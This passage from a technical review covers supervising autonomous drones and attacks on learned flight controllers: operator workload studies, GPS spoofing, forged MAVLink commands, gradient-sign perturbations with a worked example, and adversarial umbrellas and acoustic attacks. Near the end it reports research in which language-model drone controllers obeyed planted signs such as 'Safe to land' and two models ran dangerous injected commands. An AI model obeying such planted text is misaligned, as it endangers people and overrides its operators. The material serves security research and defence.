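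*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of robots one operator can supervise depends so much on the task, the interface and the robots' behavior that a universal limit is impractical. The ratios that regulators have approved support this. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) gives figures for New Zealand and Europe from a July 2025 meeting at NASA's Langley Research Center, where several regulators exchanged information on operations in which *m* people supervise *N* drones. In Australia, the drone company Swoop Aero announced an approval for five drones per pilot (ZDNet, *Swoop Aero gets green light from Australian aviation authority for drone centre*), while Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has approval for 50 (Warwick, *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*).

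| Operation | Drones per pilot |
|---|---|
| Agricultural spraying, New Zealand | up to 3 |
| Delivery and inspection, Europe | typically 4, sometimes 10 |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | up to 5 |
| Wing, Australia | up to 50 |
| A drone show described by Eurocontrol | 300 |

The figure of 50 comes from the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, not from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). CASA's *Drone delivery services* page lists east Melbourne among Wing's approved areas, and CASA says there that Wing always has a licensed pilot "at the helm". A pilot responsible for 50 drones can hardly be steering them all. By the fan-out formula, the pilot can give each drone a minute of attention every 50 minutes, or about once every five ten-minute flights.

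The United States has no general ratio of operators to drones. At the Langley meeting, Tim Beglau of the FAA said that operators of small drones can request a waiver, while operators of larger ones need an exemption from rules written for crewed aircraft. Seven companies were making deliveries under such exemptions. When the FAA judges these requests, it considers how people and software handle emergencies and how closely a person has to monitor each aircraft.

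A drone-to-pilot ratio counts only people with the title of pilot. The show in the table had two pilots for 600 drones, but also four observers and a project manager, or about 86 drones per team member. Adding people does not always help. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol told the meeting that some operations that went from one operator to two ended up in confusion because nobody had clearly divided the roles.

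### The link that supervision depends on

A remote supervisor monitors and commands the drone through a radio link. If the link works 99% of the time, a ten-minute flight includes six seconds without supervision on average. A drone that can operate safely on its own can tolerate that, but the average gives little indication of when the gaps will occur. Hills and buildings block radio in the same places on every flight, and a jammer can block it exactly when the supervisor is needed.

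The military researchers at Langley treated unreliable communication as a normal working condition. Chris Lyman of the US Army listed jamming, limited communications and inconsistent status updates among the problems the service must solve before soldiers can share control of many aircraft. A drone that depends on its supervisor for safe flight is easy to attack, because jamming one radio channel may disable every aircraft that uses it.

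A supervisor can rescue a drone only if the drone accepts commands over the link that override its controller, and a hijacker could try to send the same commands. Lyman raised a related problem with handovers, where the system has to verify that the person taking over a drone is authorized to control it, and somebody has to determine whether the system is already compromised.

Link failure is a stronger reason for limited oversight than wages are, because even an operator with unlimited money for supervisors needs a drone that can cope alone when it loses contact. A delivery drone over a city with good mobile coverage may need to fly independently for a minute, while a military drone near a jammer may have to complete its whole mission without contact.

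### Reaction time

The best-known figures for how fast people respond to a hazard come from driving. Marc Green's 2000 review, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, puts the time before a driver brakes at about 0.7 seconds when the driver expects the signal and about 1.5 seconds when the hazard is a surprise. In 1.5 seconds, MonoRace issues 750 sets of motor commands, and Hickling and colleagues' guidance network makes about 30 decisions.

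Those numbers are partly the wrong comparison, because a supervisor does not have to check every decision, only to step in before a run of bad ones does damage. Whether that is possible depends on how long the damage takes. A drone at 120 metres that loses all lift hits the ground in about five seconds, and even an alert supervisor could do little about it. A slow quadcopter three metres from a wall leaves the supervisor two seconds, which is barely enough. If false position signals push a drone sideways at one metre per second toward a boundary 300 metres away, the supervisor has five minutes.

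Constant supervision can protect a drone against slow spoofing attacks if the supervisor can see the drift. The supervisor's map may not show it, because the map usually displays the drone's own position estimate, which spoofing corrupts. Live video, a ground radar or a second positioning method could reveal the discrepancy, but without one of these, constant supervision adds very little protection against such attacks.

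When one person supervises many drones, catching an attack depends far more on which drone they are watching than on how fast they react. Suppose the supervisor watches each of 20 drones in turn for a minute. An attack that brings a drone down in ten seconds has only about a 6% chance of overlapping with that drone's minute, while one that takes 20 minutes will always overlap with it.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

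People are also bad at watching for long periods when little happens. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this in the 1940s because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing targets. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It is a problem for drone supervision because organizations flying drones would want supervisors to work shifts much longer than half an hour.

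Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* points out that designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to monitor the automation, which people are also unreliable at. Operators who rarely take control lose the skill to do so, yet they need it when the machine cannot cope. Requiring them to keep a log does not guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. For the same reason, a drone that leans to counter what it has misidentified as a crosswind would look steady to a supervisor.

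Her obvious remedy was an alarm, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. That question applies directly to on-call supervision.

Attacks on civilian drones are probably so rare that a supervisor would get almost no practice. Suppose one flight in 10,000 comes under attack. A supervisor who watches one drone at a time for 1,500 hours a year sees 9,000 ten-minute flights and about one attack. A supervisor with 20 drones is responsible for about 18 attacked flights a year. Supervising more drones leaves less attention for each, but it also brings more events, which keep the supervisor alert. The regulators at Langley similarly said, when discussing ratios, that people need regular tasks to stay aware of what is going on at high levels of automation.

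### Six pilots and 76 drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on shared supervision. The experiment tested whether working delivery pilots at Wing did worse when they had more drones to supervise. (PIC stands for pilot in command.) Wing supplied the pilots, the training facility, the simulator and the interface, and its staff triggered some of the events. The funding came through an award from the University Space Research Association, but Wing has an obvious interest in high ratios of drones to pilots.

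The researchers excluded one of the seven pilots because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six each completed two 60-minute trials on the same day, over a simulated area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth. The first trial had a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight, launched from 10 sites for three of the pilots and from 24 for the other three. The second had a target of 80 to 100 drones, launched from 24 sites. On average, 27 and 31 drones were in flight in the two versions of the first trial, and 76 in the second trial. The second trial averaged 90 drones in one week's sessions and 62 in the next, and the researchers could not find out why.

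Each trial had six ten-minute blocks, three of them routine. In the other three, one crewed aircraft approached, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad enough that the pilot should have paused deliveries. Chest straps, eye trackers, microphones and arm bands recorded the pilots' physical responses. An algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where below 20 means too little to do and 60 or more means overload.

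| | 10 sites, about 27 drones | 24 sites, about 31 drones | 24 sites, about 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Measured workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload by the pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Situation-awareness answers correct | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the trials. Late in the block with two crewed aircraft, the larger fleet raised workload slightly, but it stayed far below overload.

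The team had also built a model to predict workload, and it was badly wrong. The model used

$$w=a\,(1+0.5\ln n)$$

for the work of watching $n$ drones, where $a$ is the workload of watching one. The logarithm means that each additional drone adds less work than the one before. Going from about 29 drones to 76 should have raised workload by 18%, and the full model predicted scores of 78 and 92, both deep in overload. The pilots' measured scores were around 29 for both fleet sizes.

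Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Six pilots are too few to support that conclusion. Every pilot also supervised the large fleet second, after an hour of practice on the same sequence of events, so practice may have hidden some of the extra load. The experiment does show fairly convincingly that these pilots had attention to spare.

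The awareness scores overstate how aware the pilots were. In each block, the researchers asked three questions, such as whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. In quiet blocks, "no" was the right answer to two of them, and naming any aircraft on the screen was enough for the third. The weather block was a harder test because the pilots had to notice a change in a line of text. In the trials with fewer drones, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries about two minutes after the bad weather report appeared, and three still answered incorrectly after more than five minutes, even though most of the pilots knew roughly when to expect an update. They did much better in the second trial, which the researchers attributed to learning.

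The pilots spent 57% of their recorded viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and 19% on the display of Wing's own drones. In the trial with the large fleet, that 19% came to about nine and a half minutes per pilot for 76 drones, or seven and a half seconds per drone in the whole hour. The pilots were doing their job properly, since their main task was to decide whether to pause deliveries, but they were not checking each drone's flight path.

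The unexpected events in the study were crewed aircraft and weather, which separate tools displayed. None was an attack or involved a drone whose own readings were wrong, so the study does not show that supervisors would notice an attack. If pilots can miss an expected weather report for several minutes, it is hard to be confident they would spot an unexpected attack that leaves the display looking normal.

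### Commanding a hundred robots

Julie Adams also led an outdoor study of supervision, with real vehicles and a much busier operator. In OFFSET, a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA, teams sent swarms of flying and driving robots through mock towns on army training grounds. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of their team's two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders worked in shifts, so only one ran the swarm at a time, using a virtual reality headset.

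The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!" The commanders' workload often crossed the overload threshold, but usually not for long. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable workload estimates were in overload, and the commanders still completed their missions. However, the commanders were two trained members of the development team, so they are not a representative sample.

The commander could manage so many robots because they did not need individual direction. When the commander gave an order such as "survey this building", software picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The robots also had to work without the commander at times, because their mobile data network needed a clear line of sight to the base station and they periodically lost contact.

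OFFSET included simulated enemies, which makes it more relevant to attacks than the Wing experiment. Printed markers stood in for hostile people and explosives, and some of them could put a robot out of action over Bluetooth. The system played a sound when a robot was out of action, and a synthetic voice announced when a task had failed, so the commander did not have to discover these events by watching. One person could supervise 100 robots partly because software reported the losses. If an attacker misled a robot without triggering any such report, the commander would have to detect the problem without that help.

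Fleet size can also change during a shift, for example when drones fail or a colleague hands some over. Hunt and colleagues tested this with 34 people recruited online, who didn't need experience with drones. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants named its color and rated their mental workload.

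Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no consistent effect on accuracy. But after a small decrease, participants tended to report a higher workload than when the previous clip had shown the same number of drones, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. With changes of eight or more, that effect faded, but accuracy fell when the number increased. A disappearing dot is a much simpler signal than a subtle steering error, and Hunt and colleagues say that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

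Even so, the result is a reason not to give a supervisor eight extra drones during an emergency. NASA's planned procedure at Langley avoids this by handing over the drone in trouble, so that one person can concentrate on it. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, who leads research for NASA on these operations, told DRONELIFE (2026) that a safe ratio also depends on surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role. Adams told her group's meeting that communication demands affected workload more than the number of drones did.

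### What American rules would require

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make limited supervision routine in the United States. It covers flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), at or below 400 feet, for deliveries, farming, surveying and similar work. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, larger or riskier operations would need a flight coordinator to oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. The proposal sets no fixed ratio of drones to people, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have procedures for losing contact.

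The FAA's reasoning closely resembles that of Hickling and colleagues. In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the agency writes that the industry increasingly keeps flights safe through technology "rather than human interaction or intervention". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists one result of this approach, a "prohibition on manual pilot control", among the points that drew objections from the industry. Under such a rule, a coordinator who noticed an attack could presumably order the drone to land or return, but could not steer it.

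The proposal would also require operators to have cybersecurity policies and to report security breaches that made them lose control of a drone. Manufacturers would have to protect aircraft from intentional electronic interference. The fact sheet does not mention a requirement to detect attacks on a learned controller during flight.

None of this is law yet, and the final text may differ from the proposal. The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, and reopened part of it for comment in January 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under federal review since July 10 and was still under review in early December 2026, with a legal deadline of December 7.

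A supervisor also gives the authorities somebody to hold responsible, and the regulators at Langley agreed that responsibility should stay with people and companies. The panel discussed the danger of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails despite having had little control over it. A coordinator with 50 drones and no steering controls would likely be in that position. The presence of a supervisor is therefore poor evidence that the supervisor could have prevented a crash.

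### How much benefit supervision removes

The premise that constant supervision removes many of the benefits of autonomy is strongest for cheap, frequent flights with a separate supervisor for each drone, because wages would use up the savings. It is also strong for flights beyond reliable radio contact, where constant supervision is impossible. It is weaker for expensive inspections, or for a slow drone in a small area with a dependable link. In those cases, an operator might reasonably decide that the accidents a supervisor prevents are worth the wages.

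For most commercial fleets, the realistic alternative to constant supervision is on-call supervision, also known as supervision by exception. Suppose a drone needs help once in ten flight hours and each case takes five minutes. The fan-out is then 600/5 + 1, or 121 drones per person. At that ratio, supervision costs almost nothing per flight, and a person still handles bad weather, blocked landing sites and doubtful decisions that the software hands over.

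The 600 minutes in this calculation measure how long the software runs without calling an operator, not how long the drone flies safely. An attack that raises no alert leaves the number unchanged. Software that never called anyone would have an infinite fan-out, and a company that judged its supervision by this ratio alone would conclude that it was working very well.

Supervision by exception therefore weakens the premise about lost benefits, but it strengthens the case for automatic alerts, because the supervisor no longer watches for trouble. Some of those alerts can come from systems that were not built to recognize attacks. A warning that a drone has stopped making progress, or that an independent tracker shows it off its route, could bring in a supervisor in time to deal with a slow attack, whatever its cause. If an attack can bring a drone down in seconds, a supervisor would be alerted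 too late, so the drone needs to respond on its own.

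## How an attack misleads a learned controller

An attack can bring a drone down in seconds or minutes, depending largely on where in the control cycle the attacker interferes. Most attacks feed the neural network false information rather than altering the network itself, and the network responds as it would if the information were true.

### Points of attack in the control cycle

| Point in the cycle | What the attacker alters | What follows in flight |
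|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The position or altitude that the receiver computes | The drone leaves its route while its own estimate stays on the route |
| Motion sensors | Measured rotation or acceleration | The drone or its camera tilts to counter movement that is not happening |
| Camera or depth sensor | The image, or the scene in front of the lens | The drone avoids absent obstacles, misses real ones or follows the wrong object |
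| Radio link | Commands from the ground, or whether they arrive | The drone obeys a stranger or loses contact |
| Action command | The policy's output on its way to the motors | The drone makes a movement the policy did not choose |
| Text, on drones directed by language models | Words in the scene or in the model's input | The model treats the words as an order |

Satellite navigation is the easiest of these to attack from far away, because the real signals are very faint and most civilian receivers cannot check where a signal came from. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a spoofed signal that makes the drone's altitude reading too high, so the drone descends to correct it and eventually lands. If the error grew by half a metre per second, a drone trying to hold 60 metres would sink at the same rate and reach the ground in two minutes, while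 its display showed 60 metres throughout.

Training by trial and error doesn't protect a controller against GPS spoofing unless the training included spoofing. *ARMOR* (2025) tested an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller under GPS spoofing, and it strayed far from its path and crashed. A filter like MonoRace's, which discards position fixes far from its prediction, would probably reject a sudden jump of 100 metres. A slow drift is much harder to reject because each new fix is close to the last.

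Other sensors can fail in similar ways. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for drones run by language models, includes false IMU readings that gradually tilt the aircraft and false laser rangefinder returns that indicate obstacles where there are none.

The weak point of the radio link is often that the drone does not check who sent a message. Many drones exchange messages with the ground in a format called MAVLink. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) notes that the current version of MAVLink can sign messages to prove their origin, but that signing is optional and often off. When it is off, somebody within radio range could send commands that the drone accepts as its operator's. The paper bases this conclusion on the software's design and leaves simulated attacks for later work.

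An attacker can also alter the action after the policy has chosen it. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors Against Cyber-Attacks* (Belkadi, 2024), an undergraduate report from the University of Manchester, describes training one network to tamper with another's control signals in transit. *ASGARD* (2026) presents a defense against such tampering. Making the policy robust to bad observations does not prevent this attack, because the policy's original choice was sound. But the policy can see the effect in its next observation and try to compensate.

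### Calculating a perturbation

Spoofing replaces a whole reading. An adversarial perturbation instead changes many inputs slightly, each in whichever direction does the most harm. The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2015:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the true observation, $x'$ is the altered one, and $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast $L$ changes with each input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every input moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$.

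Take a policy with three inputs, the free distance in metres to the left, ahead and to the right. It computes a turn rate in degrees per second, with positive values meaning a right turn:

$$u = -4x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3$$

With 2 metres free on the left, 2 ahead and 3 on the right, the result is −8 + 2 + 9 = 3, a gentle turn to the right, where there is more space. The attacker wants the drone to go left, so $L = -u$, and can change each distance by at most 5 centimetres.

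| | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (m) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Weight in the policy | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient of $L$ | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Direction of the change | + | − | − |
| Altered distance (m) | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.95 |

The altered turn rate is −8.20 + 1.95 + 8.85 = 2.6 degrees per second. The attack changes it by 0.4, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.05 × (4 + 1 + 3). The drone still turns right, and nobody would notice the difference.

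A depth image has far more than three inputs, however. Suppose it has 100 by 100 pixels and each pixel's weight has a size of only 0.05. The same 5-centimetre limit now shifts the turn rate by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 25 \text{ degrees per second}$$

Random errors of 5 centimetres in every pixel would typically shift the network's output by about a quarter of a degree per second, because most of them cancel out. The calculated changes all shift the output in the same direction, so their combined effect is 100 times as large. The network would also fail the stability requirement suggested earlier, which allows a shift of at most two degrees per second for a one-centimetre change, because a change of that size can shift the output by five.

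Real policies are not linear, so the gradient can change as the input moves. The iterated form of the method takes $N$ smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left[x_n + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_n} L)\right]$$

$\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or become impossible, such as a negative distance. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies this version to a drone's navigation policy. On the three-input policy above, this version would give the same result as the single step because the weights do not change.

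The linear approximation also seems fairly accurate for real networks when perturbations are small. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) shifted the position estimates that a trained navigation policy received by between 5 millimetres and 40 centimetres, and the velocity estimates by similar amounts per second. The policy's response stayed fairly close to the local linear prediction for the smaller shifts but departed from it for the larger ones.

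### Why one wrong action is seldom enough

Researchers first studied these perturbations on networks that label photographs. An attack on such a network succeeds when one altered picture gets a wrong label, and the next picture is unaffected. In flight, a controller can usually correct a wrong decision with its next one, unless it makes several errors in a row, which an attacker can cause on purpose.

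Suppose the 25-degree attack hits the slow guidance drone from the earlier calculation. One corrupted decision turns the drone by only about two degrees. If the attack continues for two seconds, the drone turns by 50 degrees, ends up more than a metre to the side, and could well hit a wall.

A short attack can still be effective if it is well timed. MonoRace at top speed covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so an error that begins that close to a gate leaves almost no room for correction, while the same error on an open stretch might have little effect.

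Feedback can also help the attacker. If each wrong action brings the drone closer to the source of the false input, the next observation may be worse than the last.

Unlike a photo-labeling program, a flight controller cannot decline to answer and leave everything still. Its network produces an output for any input, including a blank or scrambled image, and the propellers keep turning. Even when no new command arrives, the motors have to do something, and they often repeat the last command.

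Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, studied what an attacker can do with that last fact alone. They simulated a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. A second learning program could block the controller's updates for short periods but could not change them, and the aircraft held its previous command during each block. The program received a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for blocking too much. It caused a crash in every episode against all four controllers that the researchers tested on this aircraft, three learned and one classical. Against the classical controller, a simpler schedule that blocked updates whenever this looked immediately harmful failed to cause a crash in 42% of episodes. The learning program needed about three-quarters of a second of blocked time per crash.

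A few well-placed gaps in a drone's commands can do as much damage as a long outage. This result applies to aircraft whose commands travel over a channel that an attacker can block. MonoRace computes its motor commands on board, so jamming its radio would not stop those commands from reaching the motors.

### What the attacker has to know

To calculate a gradient, an attacker needs the network's weights or a good enough copy of the network. The attacker could get the weights by buying the same model of drone and extracting its software, and one purchase may be enough because a fleet usually shares its weights. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an attacker could instead use the unencrypted position and velocity broadcasts of some aircraft to train a network that imitates their behavior, then calculate perturbations against that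 network.

The second approach relies on transfer, in which a perturbation calculated for one network also fools another. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes transfer between learned agents, but transfer can be weak. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) measured it between trackers, programs that follow a person in video. They scored printed patterns by the share of video frames in which the attack worked, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of success. Their most effective patterns averaged 53.6% against the tracker they were made for and 4.0% against other trackers. Less specialized patterns averaged 33.9% and 13.1%, respectively.

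Spoofing, jamming and forged radio commands don't need any of this. They attack the receiver or the radio protocol, so it makes no difference whether a neural network or hand-written code flies the drone.

### Attacks on flying drones

Most experiments with calculated perturbations on flight policies run in simulation, where the researcher can alter the policy's observations directly. A real attacker usually has to alter them through the camera or another sensor. Two recent projects misled commercial drones in flight, both by attacking the software that keeps the camera on a moving person.

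A drone that follows someone draws a box around the person in each image and moves forward or back to keep the box the same size. Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, exploited this with an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means that the person is farther away, so the drone approaches. If the box shrinks to half its width, the drone has to halve its distance to restore it. Some of the patterns shrink the box further as the drone gets closer, so feedback draws the drone in further.

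They flew three commercial models ten times each, without knowing how the drones' tracking software worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never close enough to hit the umbrella. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir started about 2 metres away and crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. These rates are rough because each model flew only ten times. Six successes in ten flights, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

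The paper also reports a 100% success rate, but in those tests a person carried the drone forward by hand until the box was back to its original size. Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern resembles a standing person. The drones may have followed it partly because it looked like a small person, which is a much more ordinary weakness than sensitivity to finely calculated noise.

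*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses sound to mislead a drone's tracking software. A drone's camera often sits on a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses its own motion sensor to keep the picture steady. Sound at the right frequency shakes the inside of that sensor, so the mount corrects for movement that never happened. This makes the picture drift, and the tracking software can then mistake another person nearby for its target.

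Li and colleagues tested the built-in tracking of an unnamed commercial drone as it hovered at about 5 metres. The tracker switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials, and in 80% it either switched or lost its target. The paper's headline figure of 95.5% is an average over eleven test conditions, ten of which used a drone on a platform. The flight tests relied on a device attached to the gimbal, so an attacker would need to get hold of the drone beforehand, for example by posing as a maintenance technician. A loudspeaker that did not touch the drone worked in the platform tests, but the researchers did not test it in flight.

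In their simulations, strong, gusty wind made the tracking software switch targets in at most 17.6% of runs, while the attack did so in 56% to 97%, depending on the software. Software designed to cope with an unsteady camera was no safer. It tended to stay locked on after the attack had misled it, so it followed the wrong person more often instead of losing track.

Signs can also mislead drones directed by language models. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) simulated an emergency landing in which a model that reads both images and text chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The model always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land". In a physical test with a small ground robot facing an obstacle, GPT-4o ordered the robot to proceed in 88% to 92% of cases with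 a printed sign in view, compared with 4% without one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) planted harmful instructions in the text that eleven more recent models received. Two of the models ran a dangerous command, in simulation and with the aircraft on the ground.

| Attack | Knowledge of the network | Strongest demonstration |
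|---|---|---|
| Satellite spoofing and jamming | None | Use in war |
| Gradient perturbation of a flight policy | The weights or a good copy | Simulation |
| Printed umbrella | None of the victim's; the pattern came from a public tracker | Three commercial drones in flight |
| Sound on the camera mount | None of the tracker's; an identical mount for practice | One commercial drone, hovering, with a device attached |
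| Signs for language models | Practice questions to the model | Simulated drone, real ground robot |
| Blocked control updates | Practice against the controller | Simulation |

In both flight demonstrations, the attack misled a camera tracker while the software that flew the aircraft worked correctly. The demonstrations show that an attacker can steer a drone by misleading its perception, but they provide no direct evidence that a small calculated perturbation can make a learned flight policy crash a real drone.

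### How often attacks happen outside laboratories

Jamming and spoofing are common, at least near wars. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports satellite interference on November 3 along almost the whole eastern edge of NATO. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that later that month, a Finnair flight had to climb again after interference disrupted its approach to the Finnish city of Kuopio. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, or about 57 a day.

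The evidence on drones is less clear. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian outlet, says Russian jamming and spoofing caused Ukrainian attack drones to stray toward the Baltic states and Finland. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, has counted 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones falling on Estonian territory. One of them hit a power plant's chimney. But human or technical errors in setting the routes are also possible causes, so these cases cannot all count as confirmed spoofing. The cause is also uncertain in the most famous case, the American surveillance drone that came down in Iran in 2011, because the claim that a cyberattack forced it to land comes from the Iranian government.

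None of these figures gives a rate per drone flight. The number of attacks per flight hour, $a$ in the earlier formula for the total failure rate, is unknown for civilian drones. The rate must vary enormously, from close to zero for a crop sprayer in New Zealand to near-certain attack for a drone over a front line.

There is even less evidence of attacks with calculated perturbations, and a search of news reports found no confirmed case of one used against a drone outside research. The closest example is in *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which describes Russian military vehicles painted with bold stripes that, according to experts, are meant to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explained that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images in the drone's training data, and he expected any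 particular design to work only for a short time. The stripes exploit a weakness of neural networks, but nothing suggests that anyone calculated them from a network's gradients.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. An army that had a working perturbation would have good reason to keep it secret, and an operator whose drone flew into a wall would probably blame an ordinary error. Still, attackers have easier options, such as jamming, which works on almost any drone that depends on satellite navigation, while a perturbation has to suit a particular network and may stop working after the next update.

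## Training a controller to withstand faults and attacks

An attacker can calculate an input that misleads the controller's network if they have a copy of it, and can spoof a sensor without one. The most direct defense is to train the controller to fly acceptably even when its inputs are wrong. The same training helps with ordinary faults, such as a weak motor or an off-center parcel. The evidence that it works is better for faults than for attacks, because researchers can test faults on a real drone, for example by hanging a weight on it.

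### Randomizing the training conditions

In simulation, engineers can give the drone a different mass, motor strength or sensor error in every training run. This technique, domain randomization, rewards a policy for its average performance over all of these conditions:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D}\big[R(\pi,d)\big]$$

Here $R(\pi,d)$ is the total reward policy $\pi$ earns under conditions $d$, and $D$ is the range of conditions the engineers chose. A policy that does well on this measure cannot rely on the exact weight of one aircraft.

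A policy trained on drones of many weights cannot make full use of any one of them. *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on drones weighing 250 to 500 grams and compared it with specialist policies, each trained for a single weight. On a simulated track with a sharp reversal, the general policy took 2.63 seconds with a 260-gram drone, while the specialist for that weight took 1.54 seconds. The general policy used high throttle less often because its maneuvers also had to keep heavier drones stable. However, the 260-gram specialist crashed when it flew a 440-gram drone.

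### Inferring the fault in flight

A policy that uses recent flight data does not have to compromise between possible conditions, because the data often show which ones apply. If 8 newtons of thrust accelerate a drone upward at 6.2 metres per second squared, the drone weighs about 500 grams. If the same thrust command produces only 3.5 metres per second squared, either the drone weighs 600 grams or its motors have lost a sixth of their thrust. Other readings can distinguish these causes, since a single weak motor also tips the drone to one side.

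Teacher-student training builds this inference into the controller in three steps:

1. In simulation, a teacher network receives the true fault, such as a 20% loss of thrust in one motor, and compresses it into a few numbers. The policy learns by reinforcement learning to fly with these numbers as inputs.
2. A student network receives only recent sensor readings or commands. It learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers, which serve as the correct answers.
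3. On the real drone, the student replaces the teacher, and the policy stays the same.

The policy can therefore learn how to respond to a fault without having to learn to recognize it at the same time.

In *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation*, Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2024) used this method to control two real quadcopters weighing 267 and 985 grams. Their teacher compressed 34 properties of the aircraft and its surroundings into eight numbers. The student estimated those numbers from the last 100 pairs of readings and commands, which cover a fifth of a second. The same networks flew both drones without any tuning.

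The team compared them with a conventional controller that engineers had tuned for each aircraft. The figures below are typical (root-mean-square) position errors.

| Test | Drone | Tuned controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Small | 1.7 cm | 3.3 cm |
| No disturbance | Large | 4.6 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Off-center weight | Small | 26 cm | 13 cm |
| Off-center weight | Large | 40 cm | 17 cm |
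| 20% thrust loss in one motor | Small | 47 cm | 33 cm |
| 20% thrust loss in one motor | Large | A person had to intervene | 57 cm |

The learned controller was slightly less accurate in normal flight but much more accurate under a fault. Each figure comes from only three flights, and indoor tracking cameras supplied the drone's position to the higher-level controller. The motor test involved a 20% loss of thrust, which is fairly mild for what the paper's abstract calls "motor failures". Training had included motors that ran up to 30% too slowly, which cuts their thrust by up to about half.

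This work had a well-known forerunner. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of real flight in six wind conditions. The network learned general patterns in how air pushes on a moving drone. In flight, the controller left the network alone and adjusted only a small set of multipliers:

$$\hat f=\phi(x)\,\hat a$$

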